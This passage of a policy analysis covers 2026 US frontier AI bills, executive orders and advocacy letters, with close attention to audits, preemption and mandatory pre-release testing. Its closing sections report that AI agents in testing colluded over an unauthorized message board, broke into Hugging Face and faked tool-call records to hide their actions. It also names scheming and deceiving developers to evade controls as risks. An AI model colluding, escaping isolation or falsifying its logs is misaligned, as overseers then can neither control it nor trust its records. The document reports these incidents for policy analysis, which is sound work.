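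AI Central's *Free to Build* explains that the line between development and use matters because state rules on use govern how an employer or hospital applies AI, but a model's dangerous capabilities arise earlier, when the developer trains and tests it. Public Citizen condemned the draft for taking away states' authority to protect consumers, workers and children. Most such laws concern use, so the draft would leave them in place. But a state might reasonably want to protect children by regulating a model's training data, and the draft would prevent that.

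Sacha Haworth, who directs the watchdog group Tech Oversight Project, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and trades away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return". Her point about a ceiling is fair, since states could not add stricter rules on development. The rest goes too far, because the draft explicitly preserves general laws and laws on the use of AI, and it provides compulsory audits in return.

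The Examiner also reported that the draft would not override frontier model laws such as the one Illinois had just passed. The draft's text makes that doubtful, because it would stop states from continuing to enforce laws on development, and the Illinois law requires developers to have safety frameworks and audits. Provisions that apply only after release, perhaps including some incident reporting requirements, would be more likely to remain enforceable.

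House Democrats were another obstacle. The leaders of the party's commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix. Lieu had led the bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte and introduced a bill with him only weeks before.

The testing and audit provisions drew fewer objections, though one safety group complained early on that the plan did too little. The Examiner also listed industry among the draft's opponents. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety but considered it "net-negative" as written because of its sweeping preemption. On that view, the sponsors could win over critics without weakening the audits.

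### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the draft's basic design but changes most of its important details.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
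| Audit of whether the developer follows its framework | By an IVO every six months | By an independent auditor every year |
| Assessment of whether safeguards are adequate | By an IVO every six months | By an IVO at least every six months, but only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Publication of findings | Combined summaries from CAISI | A summary and redacted report from the developer within 30 days |
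| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | None | Emergency orders by the Commerce Secretary |
| Overseer | CAISI's director | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Authorized funding | $100 million a year for fiscal 2027–2029 | No amount |
| State laws barred | Any that specifically regulate AI development | Those that put new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
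| Expiry | Three years | None |

#### Audits

The bill would require more companies to have frameworks but probably fewer to have licensed auditors. For example, a developer might have earned $600 million last year, its first with significant sales, and spent $3 billion on AI over three years. The draft would require an IVO to judge that developer's safeguards twice a year, while the bill would require only an annual audit of whether the developer had followed its own framework. The auditor would not need a government licence or have to assess the quality of the framework.

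For the largest developers, the bill is stricter in some respects. IVOs would have to consider risks from models that a company uses internally and has never released, and to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside researchers could read at least part of each assessment once it was published, whereas under the draft they would have depended on CAISI's summaries.

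The sponsors also fixed a bad incentive in the draft, which would have required CAISI to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. An IVO could have lost its licence because a developer ignored its warning. The bill protects an IVO that identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

The start date is weaker, because the duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the government licensed one with the capacity to take on the work. If no suitable organization applied, or if the Under Secretary were slow to issue licences, the duty would not begin. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office to report annually on whether the market has enough auditors, but it sets no fallback if there are too few.

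The bill widened the draft's definition of an incident in one way and narrowed it in another. Developers would have to report a model that deceived them to get around their controls, if this happened outside a test and showed that catastrophic risk had materially increased. But the bill dropped the draft's general category for failures of a model's safeguards. Getting past a chatbot's protections without causing serious harm might therefore have been a reportable incident under the draft but not under the bill.

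#### Emergency orders

The most important addition would authorize the Commerce Secretary to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could then act on what it learned about dangerous models from compulsory audits.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order. Before issuing it, the Secretary would give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too immediate. The developer would then have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from that request to decide. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. Before then, the Secretary could replace it with a 90-day final order, but only with a written finding, and could renew the final order based on new findings.

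A developer could challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, but ordinarily not a provisional one, so it might lose several weeks of sales before a judge considered its case. In the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order, but would also decide whether it did. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and people who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

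This procedure would also restrain the government, because the bill makes it the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, Anthropic could have argued that Lutnick's restrictions on its models were invalid because he had not followed the procedure. But he relied on export controls, and a future Secretary could do the same and cite foreign access instead of catastrophic risk. The bill would limit arbitrary orders only if courts looked beyond the stated reason.

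The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice. If the Commerce Department had published relevant test methods, a final order, but not a provisional one, would need a technical assessment that applied them. The bill therefore gives technical evidence a stronger role in these decisions than it had in June, but does not require the government to test the model before acting.

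#### CAISI's role

The draft put CAISI in charge of the whole system, but the FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI. The new Under Secretary, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, would handle rulemaking, incident reports and auditor licensing.

Committee boundaries probably explain much of this. Trahan's office describes the FRONTIER Act as an update of the draft's "Commerce-focused portions". By July, Obernolte's bill on CAISI (H.R. 9363) had already passed the House Science Committee. It would add CAISI to the same place in federal law, under the same section number, as the draft. If Congress passed both bills as written, CAISI would test models, and another part of the Commerce Department, under a different Under Secretary, would supervise the private auditors. Neither bill specifies how the two would share results.

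*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes how little support the bill gives the new official. The bill mentions the post in its definitions but authorizes no general budget for it. Developers' registration fees would cover only the cost of registration. The official would have 180 days to write rules for a new industry of auditors, and so would need staff immediately.

The same article objects that the Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. One reason to allow increases is that many models above the threshold may be unremarkable within a few years. Analysts project that about 30 models will pass it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. But as training methods improve, a developer may also be able to build a dangerous model with less computation.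 The bill tells the Under Secretary to consider such improvements but only allows the threshold to be raised in response.

#### State laws

The FRONTIER Act's bar on state laws is narrower than the draft's but has no end date. It stops states from requiring developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The bill explicitly protects state laws on children's safety, the use of AI, and state governments' own purchases. Because the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, a state could probably still regulate a small biology model.

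The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations", but it is not entirely clear whether this covers existing laws. "New" could mean only obligations created after the bill passed, and a company and a state could spend years in court over the word. The sponsors seem to want a broader reading. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which legislators had all passed before Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill.

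Unlike the draft Great American AI Act, the FRONTIER Act would not protect employees from retaliation for reporting violations. But its bar on state laws does not mention whistleblowers, so state protections for them should remain in force.

### Responses to the bill

Five days after the bill was introduced, Rep. Lori Trahan's office published *What They're Saying*, which quotes praise from people at nine organizations. It calls them a "broad coalition", though they had not signed a joint letter and not all of them formally endorsed the bill.

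Bullock's change of view was the most striking. In July, he argued in Lawfare that the draft would do more harm than good. Later that month, he called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still saw flaws in it and thought passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift".

Encode AI, an advocacy group that had signed both 2024 letters as Encode Justice, was more cautious. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, considered the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft but said important issues remained. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date. Its policy director, Nat Purser, had been concerned about the draft but said the narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions changed her mind.

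AVERI also wanted the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. This objection is serious because the July bill did not close the draft's timing gap. States would lose their power immediately, but developers would have a year to publish frameworks, and IVO assessments would start even later. Delaying preemption would solve the problem, and developers would face only a temporary overlap between state and federal rules.

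The bill also appealed to people who wanted light regulation. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, liked that it focused on a handful of companies and left everyone else free. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, wanted a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill provides only some of that accountability. An IVO could lose its licence for poor work, but the bill keeps the draft's protection from lawsuits, so most victims of a catastrophe could not hold the IVO accountable in court.

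Trahan's office did not quote ARI, which had helped lead both 2024 letters, or any AI developer or large trade association. The sponsors evidently had no public praise from the industry to cite in the first week, though this does not show that any of these groups opposed the bill.

#### Public Knowledge changes sides

Public Knowledge opposed the draft because its preemption clause would bar states from adopting even light rules on AI transparency and evaluation. After the July revision, the group's Nicholas Garcia called the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)" and argued that frontier AI needs "real rules, not voluntary guardrails". In *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, Rep. Lori Trahan's office attributes the group's change in position to the narrower preemption clause, which it says answered the group's central concern.

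That explanation is incomplete because the FRONTIER Act would still stop states from making their own transparency and evaluation rules for catastrophic risks from frontier models. States would regain power over other subjects, such as training data for models used by children, but they still could not regulate much of what Public Knowledge had mentioned in June.

Garcia's emphasis on evaluating models during development, before release and afterwards suggests that the group may have decided binding federal rules were worth the loss. If so, the stronger federal duties mattered as well as the narrower bar, and a sponsor who offered only one might not have won the endorsement.

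### The November outlines

The FRONTIER Act made little formal progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) considers the bill the strongest federal regulation of the industry yet proposed but doubts that Congress will pass it without weakening it.

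On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revised bill with "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast. Federal rules would set a minimum, and states could keep or pass more protective laws. If Illinois required audits every three months, for example, its rule would survive, but developers in a state that required less than the federal minimum would still have to meet that minimum.

Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the revision would expand incident reporting. It would also require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

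Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released a rival outline the same day. Their Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would also require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, describes the plan as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws.

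The two outlines agree on the question that caused most of the trouble in June. Maloy's support shows that Democrats were not alone in backing a floor. She wanted companies to show that they had "done their homework" before wide release, and she wanted Utah to be able to set its own safeguards. Beyer said the three sponsors were still seeking advice on the text from experts and safety leaders.

### Outside pressure and other explanations

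The July revision is good evidence that outside groups can change a bill. The sponsors asked for comments, critics focused on preemption, and the sponsors narrowed it seven weeks later. Scott Peters, one of the Democrats behind the draft, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Purser and Calvin, who had taken part in the discussions, also said the sponsors had listened.

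Sponsors and advocates both have reasons to give these accounts. Sponsors want to reward groups whose support they need, and advocates want to show that their work had results. The sponsors may also have made a clause in the draft broad so that they could concede part of it later. Nobody outside their offices can tell how much they would have conceded without the letters.

Pressure from Democratic members of Congress could also explain the change. Lieu and his colleagues had rejected the draft outright, and a bipartisan bill could not last long without more Democratic support. This explanation partly overlaps with outside pressure, because unions, consumer groups and state lawmakers often work through their members of Congress.

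State laws may have influenced the audit provisions. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, and the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit resembles that requirement. The governor signed the Illinois law on 6 July, between the draft and the bill. OpenAI had endorsed the law, according to Mondaq, so the sponsors knew that at least one leading developer could accept such audits. But the Illinois legislature had approved the measure in May, so they could have known most of this in June.

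The June dispute over Anthropic's models is a more likely cause of the emergency orders than outside pressure over state laws, since none of the objections to preemption required such orders. The dispute showed that the government was willing to restrict a model but lacked a clear procedure for doing so. The bill combines a new power with a hearing, time limits and a ban on other routes, which looks like a response to that episode, though the sponsors have not said so.

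In the same week as the bill, OpenAI disclosed that a model had broken into Hugging Face. The incident probably did more to draw attention to the bill than to shape it. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, cited the incident, and Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy thought the sponsors were "watching the same news as the rest of us". But the bill's text is dated 22 July and has about 16 pages on emergency orders, most of which the sponsors must have drafted before the news broke.

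The November change looks more like a result of the election. In letters and statements in June, opponents of preemption had asked for stricter state laws to survive, but in July they got only a narrower bar on state laws. Trahan offered them the rest two weeks after voters gave Democrats at least 259 House seats and a Senate majority. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The election gave Trahan a reason to believe she could pass what the opponents wanted without Obernolte.

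She may be able to do so in the House, but Trump will still be president, and in March his White House asked for a uniform national standard. BSA and ITI supported a draft that would have protected their members from state laws on development. A federal floor would impose new duties on developers and still let California, New York and Illinois demand more, so the trade associations would have much less reason to help the bill through the Senate or ask the president to sign it.

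## Conservative groups and bills for mandatory testing before release

The FRONTIER Act would leave the regular checking of frontier models to private auditors. Some groups and lawmakers want the government itself to examine the most powerful models before the public can use them. In May 2026 more than 60 conservative figures asked President Trump to require this by executive order, but the order he signed on 2 June kept testing voluntary. Two bills in Congress would make testing mandatory, one through the Energy Department and the other through the National Security Agency (NSA).

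### The Humans First letter

On 15 May, Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns for tighter control of AI, sent a letter to Trump rather than to Congress. According to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*, the signatories asked him to order mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting and government approval of frontier systems before release.

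The signatories mainly argued that the government should treat AI that could help design bioweapons or break into infrastructure with "the same seriousness and care" as nuclear materials, which it controls, and aircraft, which it certifies. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) also quotes their view that companies cannot be trusted "to police themselves". Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* reports that they also objected to any private corporation having "unilateral authority" to deploy such technology.

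The comparison with aircraft is a better argument for testing AI models than for requiring official approval to release them. An aircraft manufacturer can show that its design meets published safety standards. There is no agreed standard for how much help with a bioweapon is too much for an AI model to give. Until there is one, an official who approves or rejects a model will rely largely on personal judgement.

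The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* names several signatories, including former Trump chief strategist Steve Bannon, Humans First chair Amy Kremer, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute. About three dozen signatories were church leaders. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI also signed, three months after endorsing Todd Young's Senate bill, which would keep testing voluntary.

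Some Trump supporters doubt that Humans First is a genuine conservative movement. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) traces it to a project of the Center for AI Safety, which helped lead the 2024 letter on NIST's funding. Early money came from Open Philanthropy, a funder backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In March 2026 Humans First held a meeting in New York for activists from the left and right, and a month later relaunched as a conservative group under Kremer. Critics called it "astroturf", a campaign by wealthy interests made to look like a popular movement.

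Kremer replied that Humans First was already independent when she joined and had taken no money from Moskovitz. Her reply addresses the charge about money but not the one about where the policy came from. Still, the group's origins are weak evidence of what its signatories believe. Bannon had been warning his podcast audience about AI for more than a year, and he told Axios that the letter took the campaign to the "next level".

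Republican voters may also be more open to testing than the White House. Fortune (2026) reported a Future of Life Institute poll in which 79% of them favoured government testing of AI models before release. The institute campaigns for such testing, and one of its staff had signed the letter. The question, as Fortune reported it, was about testing, so the result does not show that these voters want the government to approve each release.

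The White House had mostly taken the opposite view. Axios reported that even officials who supported evaluations had backed away from government approval. Daniel Schiff, a policy scientist at Purdue University, doubted that the letter alone would change much, but he thought a coalition that could fund candidates and speak to churches might have more influence over time.

### ARI's proposal to use federal contracts

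Four days before Humans First sent its letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent Trump a more detailed plan. Its president, Brad Carson, welcomed reports that the administration meant to screen frontier models before release. He proposed requiring developers to complete a government evaluation and receive a "greenlight" before they could hold federal contracts.

Making evaluation a condition of federal business would avoid some of the legal trouble with ordering a company to hand over a model, because the government would be acting as a customer. A developer that refused the evaluation could still release its model, but it would lose federal business. The plan would work only on companies that valued this business more than an early release. Anthropic had shown earlier in 2026 that a developer might put other priorities ahead of federal business. It refused to let the Pentagon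 use its models for "any lawful purpose", Gizmodo reported, and the government then designated the company a supply chain risk.

Carson also wanted developers to report on cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks. He cited Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which is better suited to requiring reports than to compelling access to a model.

ARI's plan would decide who must take part based on the developer instead of the model. It would cover companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing to train frontier models in the past year, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. Carson argued that a model's abilities increasingly depend on the software around it and the computing power it uses when running, which a threshold based on training computation would miss. His thresholds would exempt small companies, including any whose model was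 unusually dangerous.

CAISI would be at least a technical adviser. Carson did not specify who would give the greenlight or what result a model would need. He did include several protections against abuse:

- reviewers would stand aside if their agency was in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer
- independent researchers would advise alongside experts from the leading companies
- the government would publish its methods and findings, except for trade secrets and dangerous details
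- the Government Accountability Office could audit the process

Carson called an executive order "a necessary first step" but warned that the next administration could easily reverse it. He asked Trump to work with Congress on a statute and on an enforcement office in the Commerce Department that could impose civil penalties.

### The executive order of 2 June

In late May, Trump abruptly postponed an order he had been about to sign, according to Tech Policy Press. The version he later signed was nearly identical, but BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm, identified two notable changes. The signed order allows the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in the May draft. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed order also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

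These changes show little sign that Humans First influenced the order. The Humans First signatories had asked for compulsory approval, but the administration shortened a voluntary review.

The White House order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the scheme. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and a developer may ask whether its model qualifies. The 30 days of access come before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, which may be well before public release. The developer and the government can jointly choose which partners get early access, so that banks or utilities, for example, can fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.

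Only cyber capabilities determine coverage, so a model that was unusually helpful to someone making a pathogen but poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme. The order does not describe what happens if the government finds a serious problem. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue to hold the government to the 30 days.

The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, praised the order in *AFPI Responds to New AI EO* for letting national security agencies test models "in a voluntary and timely manner". It wanted something different from the president than Humans First did. In *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), Future of Life Institute president Anthony Aguirre called the order a step in the right direction but said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough".

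### Licensing in practice

The order disclaims mandatory licensing, but the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that the scheme, though "voluntary in form", created a substantial system for reviewing models before release. In October 2026, an analysis in Lawfare called the administration's system de facto licensing.

*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in June the government made Anthropic withdraw its newest models and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Fortune (2026) says OpenAI was "forced" to delay the full release, a stronger word than "asked" but a relevant one, because a request is hard to refuse when the government has just blocked a competitor's product.

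The claim persuasively describes how developers must have seen their position. By July, a company with a powerful new model had good reason to think it needed the government's consent.

Blaming Trump's order is less persuasive. Both interventions came before the voluntary scheme was due to exist. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic under export control law, so the order did not create the power it used. The order also did not prevent the department from using that power, because the order's disclaimer applies only to its own section on frontier models and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers.

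Formal licensing would normally have given the companies known criteria and a right of appeal. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models at the end of June but "reserves the right to reevaluate", so Anthropic did not learn how to keep its next model from being restricted. Lau and colleagues add that lawmakers of both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and that the company Legion LegalTech sued over them.

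Five Senate Democrats wrote to the administration in August, complaining of unpredictable decisions and unclear standards (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They asked for an explanation within 30 days and argued that a rigorous process "requires a statutory framework" (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They thought clear rules would strengthen national security by giving companies a reason to keep building trusted American models.

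### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had already proposed compulsory testing on 29 September 2025. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up an evaluation programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

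Developers would have to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over any material it needed, which could include a system's code, training data and weights. Nobody could release a system without meeting these duties, and violators would owe at least $1 million a day.

The department would test for dangers including loss of control, use as a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a system deceives the people running it. It would also test for serious damage to civil liberties, competition and labour markets. In the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), both sponsors mention workers and civil liberties as well as security.

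The department would give the developer a report on the risks it had found, but the bill does not require the developer to fix them. A company that cooperated fully could release its system even after an alarming report. The results would inform a plan for permanent oversight, due within 360 days, which would have to recommend standards and licensing requirements. The programme would also have to develop options for controlling superintelligence, possibly including nationalization.

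Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called this "a de facto regulatory scheme" because of the penalties for withholding information, and predicted that it would grow into active regulation. The prediction is reasonable, since the bill orders the department to plan for such regulation. But Congress would have to pass another law before the government could reject a system for failing a test.

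A more immediate problem is that the department could end up holding the weights of every leading American model, which would make it an obvious target for foreign spies. The bill has no section on protecting weights or trade secrets. It also provides no new money, although the tests would need secure facilities and skilled staff.

ARI welcomed the bill. In *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, MacKenzie described it as a way to manage the risks of advanced AI through testing before deployment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, published a supportive analysis, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), which approves of the disclosure rules but regrets that developers would not have to report a system before training it or using it internally.

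The bill's definition of a covered developer includes developers that have taken steps to start a training run, so the Energy Secretary might be able to request information before release. But developers would not have to announce the run, so the Secretary might not know to ask.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had sponsored the Senate's 2024 bill on the testing office, joined as a cosponsor in March 2026. Her position as a subcommittee chair might help the bill get a hearing, but industry opposition could still stop it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). Hawley and Blumenthal pressed Senate leaders for a vote in September.

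The ATOMIC Act, a narrower bill from House members Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs, would require Energy Department tests only for nuclear risks, such as a system revealing sensitive information about nuclear technology. It would apply to companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years. KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks* lists the AI Policy Network as an endorser and notes that the bill, unlike Hawley and Blumenthal's, protects trade secrets.

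### The American AI Security Act

Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler's House bill would go further by making release depend on the reviewers' findings. Gottheimer announced it on 18 September 2026. The Commerce Department would write the rules on which models are covered, and the NSA would examine whether those models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. According to MeriTalk, a developer would need a review before first releasing a model and again after changing it substantially.

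New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* specifies that the NSA could extend its 30-day review only once. If a developer submits a model on 1 March, the first period ends on 31 March, and an extension would run to 30 April. If the NSA makes recommendations on 20 April, the developer must generally carry them out before release. If the government has not finished by 30 April, the developer can release the model.

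Allowing developers to release a model when the agency misses its deadline protects them from unexplained delays, but it also makes safety depend on the agency's staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this problem about a separate proposal for compulsory CAISI evaluations with the same rule, concluding that such a barrier "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

The workload need not be enormous. The institute counts roughly five frontier developers. If each submitted four new or substantially changed models a year, the NSA would have 20 reviews. With 30 days for each, the average number under way at once would be

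20 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 1.6

and if every review took 60 days, it would be about 3.3. The trouble would come when several companies released models in the same month, as competitors often do. An overworked NSA might then miss its deadlines, or it might send hasty recommendations to stop the clock.

Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reported that federal cost-cutting had already gutted government security teams. Gottheimer argues that private testers can't replace a government review because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. He is probably right about clearances, but Congress would have to pay for capacity whether the testing was private or governmental.

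The table compares the proposals with the June order.

| | Who tests | Must developers take part? | Could the outcome stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans First letter | The government | Yes | Yes, if the government refused approval |
| ARI's contract proposal | CAISI, at least as technical adviser | Only to win federal contracts | No, but the company would lose federal business |
| Executive order of 2 June | NSA and other agencies | No | No |
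| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Yes | No, as long as the developer had taken part |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Yes | Yes, until the developer carried out the recommendations or the government missed its deadline |

### Arguments over approval before release

Supporters of approval point out that a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June, but cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. A company racing its competitors also has a strong reason to read an ambiguous test result favourably. A reviewer with the power to stop a release could do so even if the company wanted to go ahead.

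Approval before release would still miss dangers that arise earlier. Carson noted in May that unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos while Anthropic still restricted it to selected organizations, and he wanted incident reports whether or not a model was public. The break-in at Hugging Face in July happened during OpenAI's own evaluation of its models, so a pre-release requirement like the one in Gottheimer's bill would not have applied to that test. After the break-in, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others asked Trump for an investigation and for rules on companies' internal testing, as well as evaluation before deployment.

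The objection that review delays releases is strongest when competitors are close behind. A 60-day review matters little to a country that leads by several years, but much more to one that leads by a few months. Delay also keeps useful tools from defenders, although giving trusted partners early access reduces this problem. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation". The same week, Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX". A short deadline could address Johnson's concern but not Trump's position, which leaves little reason to review models at all.

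Secrecy has drawn objections from both left and right. On 9 September, 28 groups asked Trump to publish the framework that his agencies had written under the June order. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, whose signatories ranged from Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress could not sensibly write guardrails into law without seeing it. They accepted that the government might withhold parts for security reasons. This exception is sensible for the exact test questions, since developers could train for them if they were published, but the government could publish the rules on who is covered and how a review ends without that risk.

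Political misuse is harder to prevent, because an official who can block a model can also threaten to block one. Under Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, the NSA could review a company's model while the company was suing the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of. Anthropic sued the department twice after it labelled the company a supply chain risk. ARI's recusal rule would exclude the NSA from such a review, but someone else with the right clearances would then have to do it. The Humans First signatories trusted Trump to approve models, but they would have given every later president the same power.

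Courts could check the government's power to block a model. Senators Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar discussed a bill in September that would involve federal courts in such decisions, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Companies could challenge a decision, and government auditors could test their products. Anthropic's chief executive had also called for limits on arbitrary blocking. But judges are slower than officials, and much of the evidence would be classified. A workable law would probably need a short emergency period followed by a hearing, much as the FRONTIER Act provides.

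Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which suggests he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' new Senate majority at 56 to 44. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even if every Democrat supported a mandatory testing bill, it would need at least four Republicans, presumably including Hawley.

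## The September 2026 letter to Senate leaders

On 16 September 2026, 20 advocacy groups and five individuals asked Senate leaders to impose binding safety standards and mandatory independent evaluation on developers of advanced AI, and to let states pass stricter laws. No AI company signed the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published. In 2024, ARI had campaigned alongside OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta for an office to run voluntary tests of AI models.

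The Senate did not pass a bill before the November election. Two weeks after the letter, the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. In October Senator Maria Cantwell released a framework that largely matched the letter on standards and testing but took no position on state laws.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The signatories based their case partly on "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents". The best known took place in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face. Two nonprofits that study AI risks, Redwood Research and Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), published an independent review on 26 August.

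According to MeriTalk's summary of the findings that lawmakers cited, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated through an unauthorized message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also explored ways to alter or hide records of their actions, for example by faking a "tool call", the logged step in which an agent uses a program or service. The reviewers found successful fakes in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, though they described the faking as small-scale.

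OpenAI took about a week to learn that its model had hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems from test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Meta disclosed a similar incident.

These facts are good evidence that a company can fail to notice what its own models are doing, and that outsiders should check. They are weaker evidence that voluntary arrangements never work, because Congress learned most of the details from a review that presumably depended on OpenAI's cooperation. But OpenAI could have refused, and no law would have required another company to allow such a review.

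The break-in strengthened existing demands. ARI had called for mandatory testing in the spring, and Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill for compulsory evaluation was almost a year old. The incident also led to some new proposals. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited it on 9 September when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have NIST write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

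The more immediate cause of the rush of activity in mid-September was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, who accused the leading companies of acting irresponsibly. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reported that Congress reacted more broadly than it had to earlier warnings from company employees. The ARI letter cites both the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts".

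### What the signatories wanted

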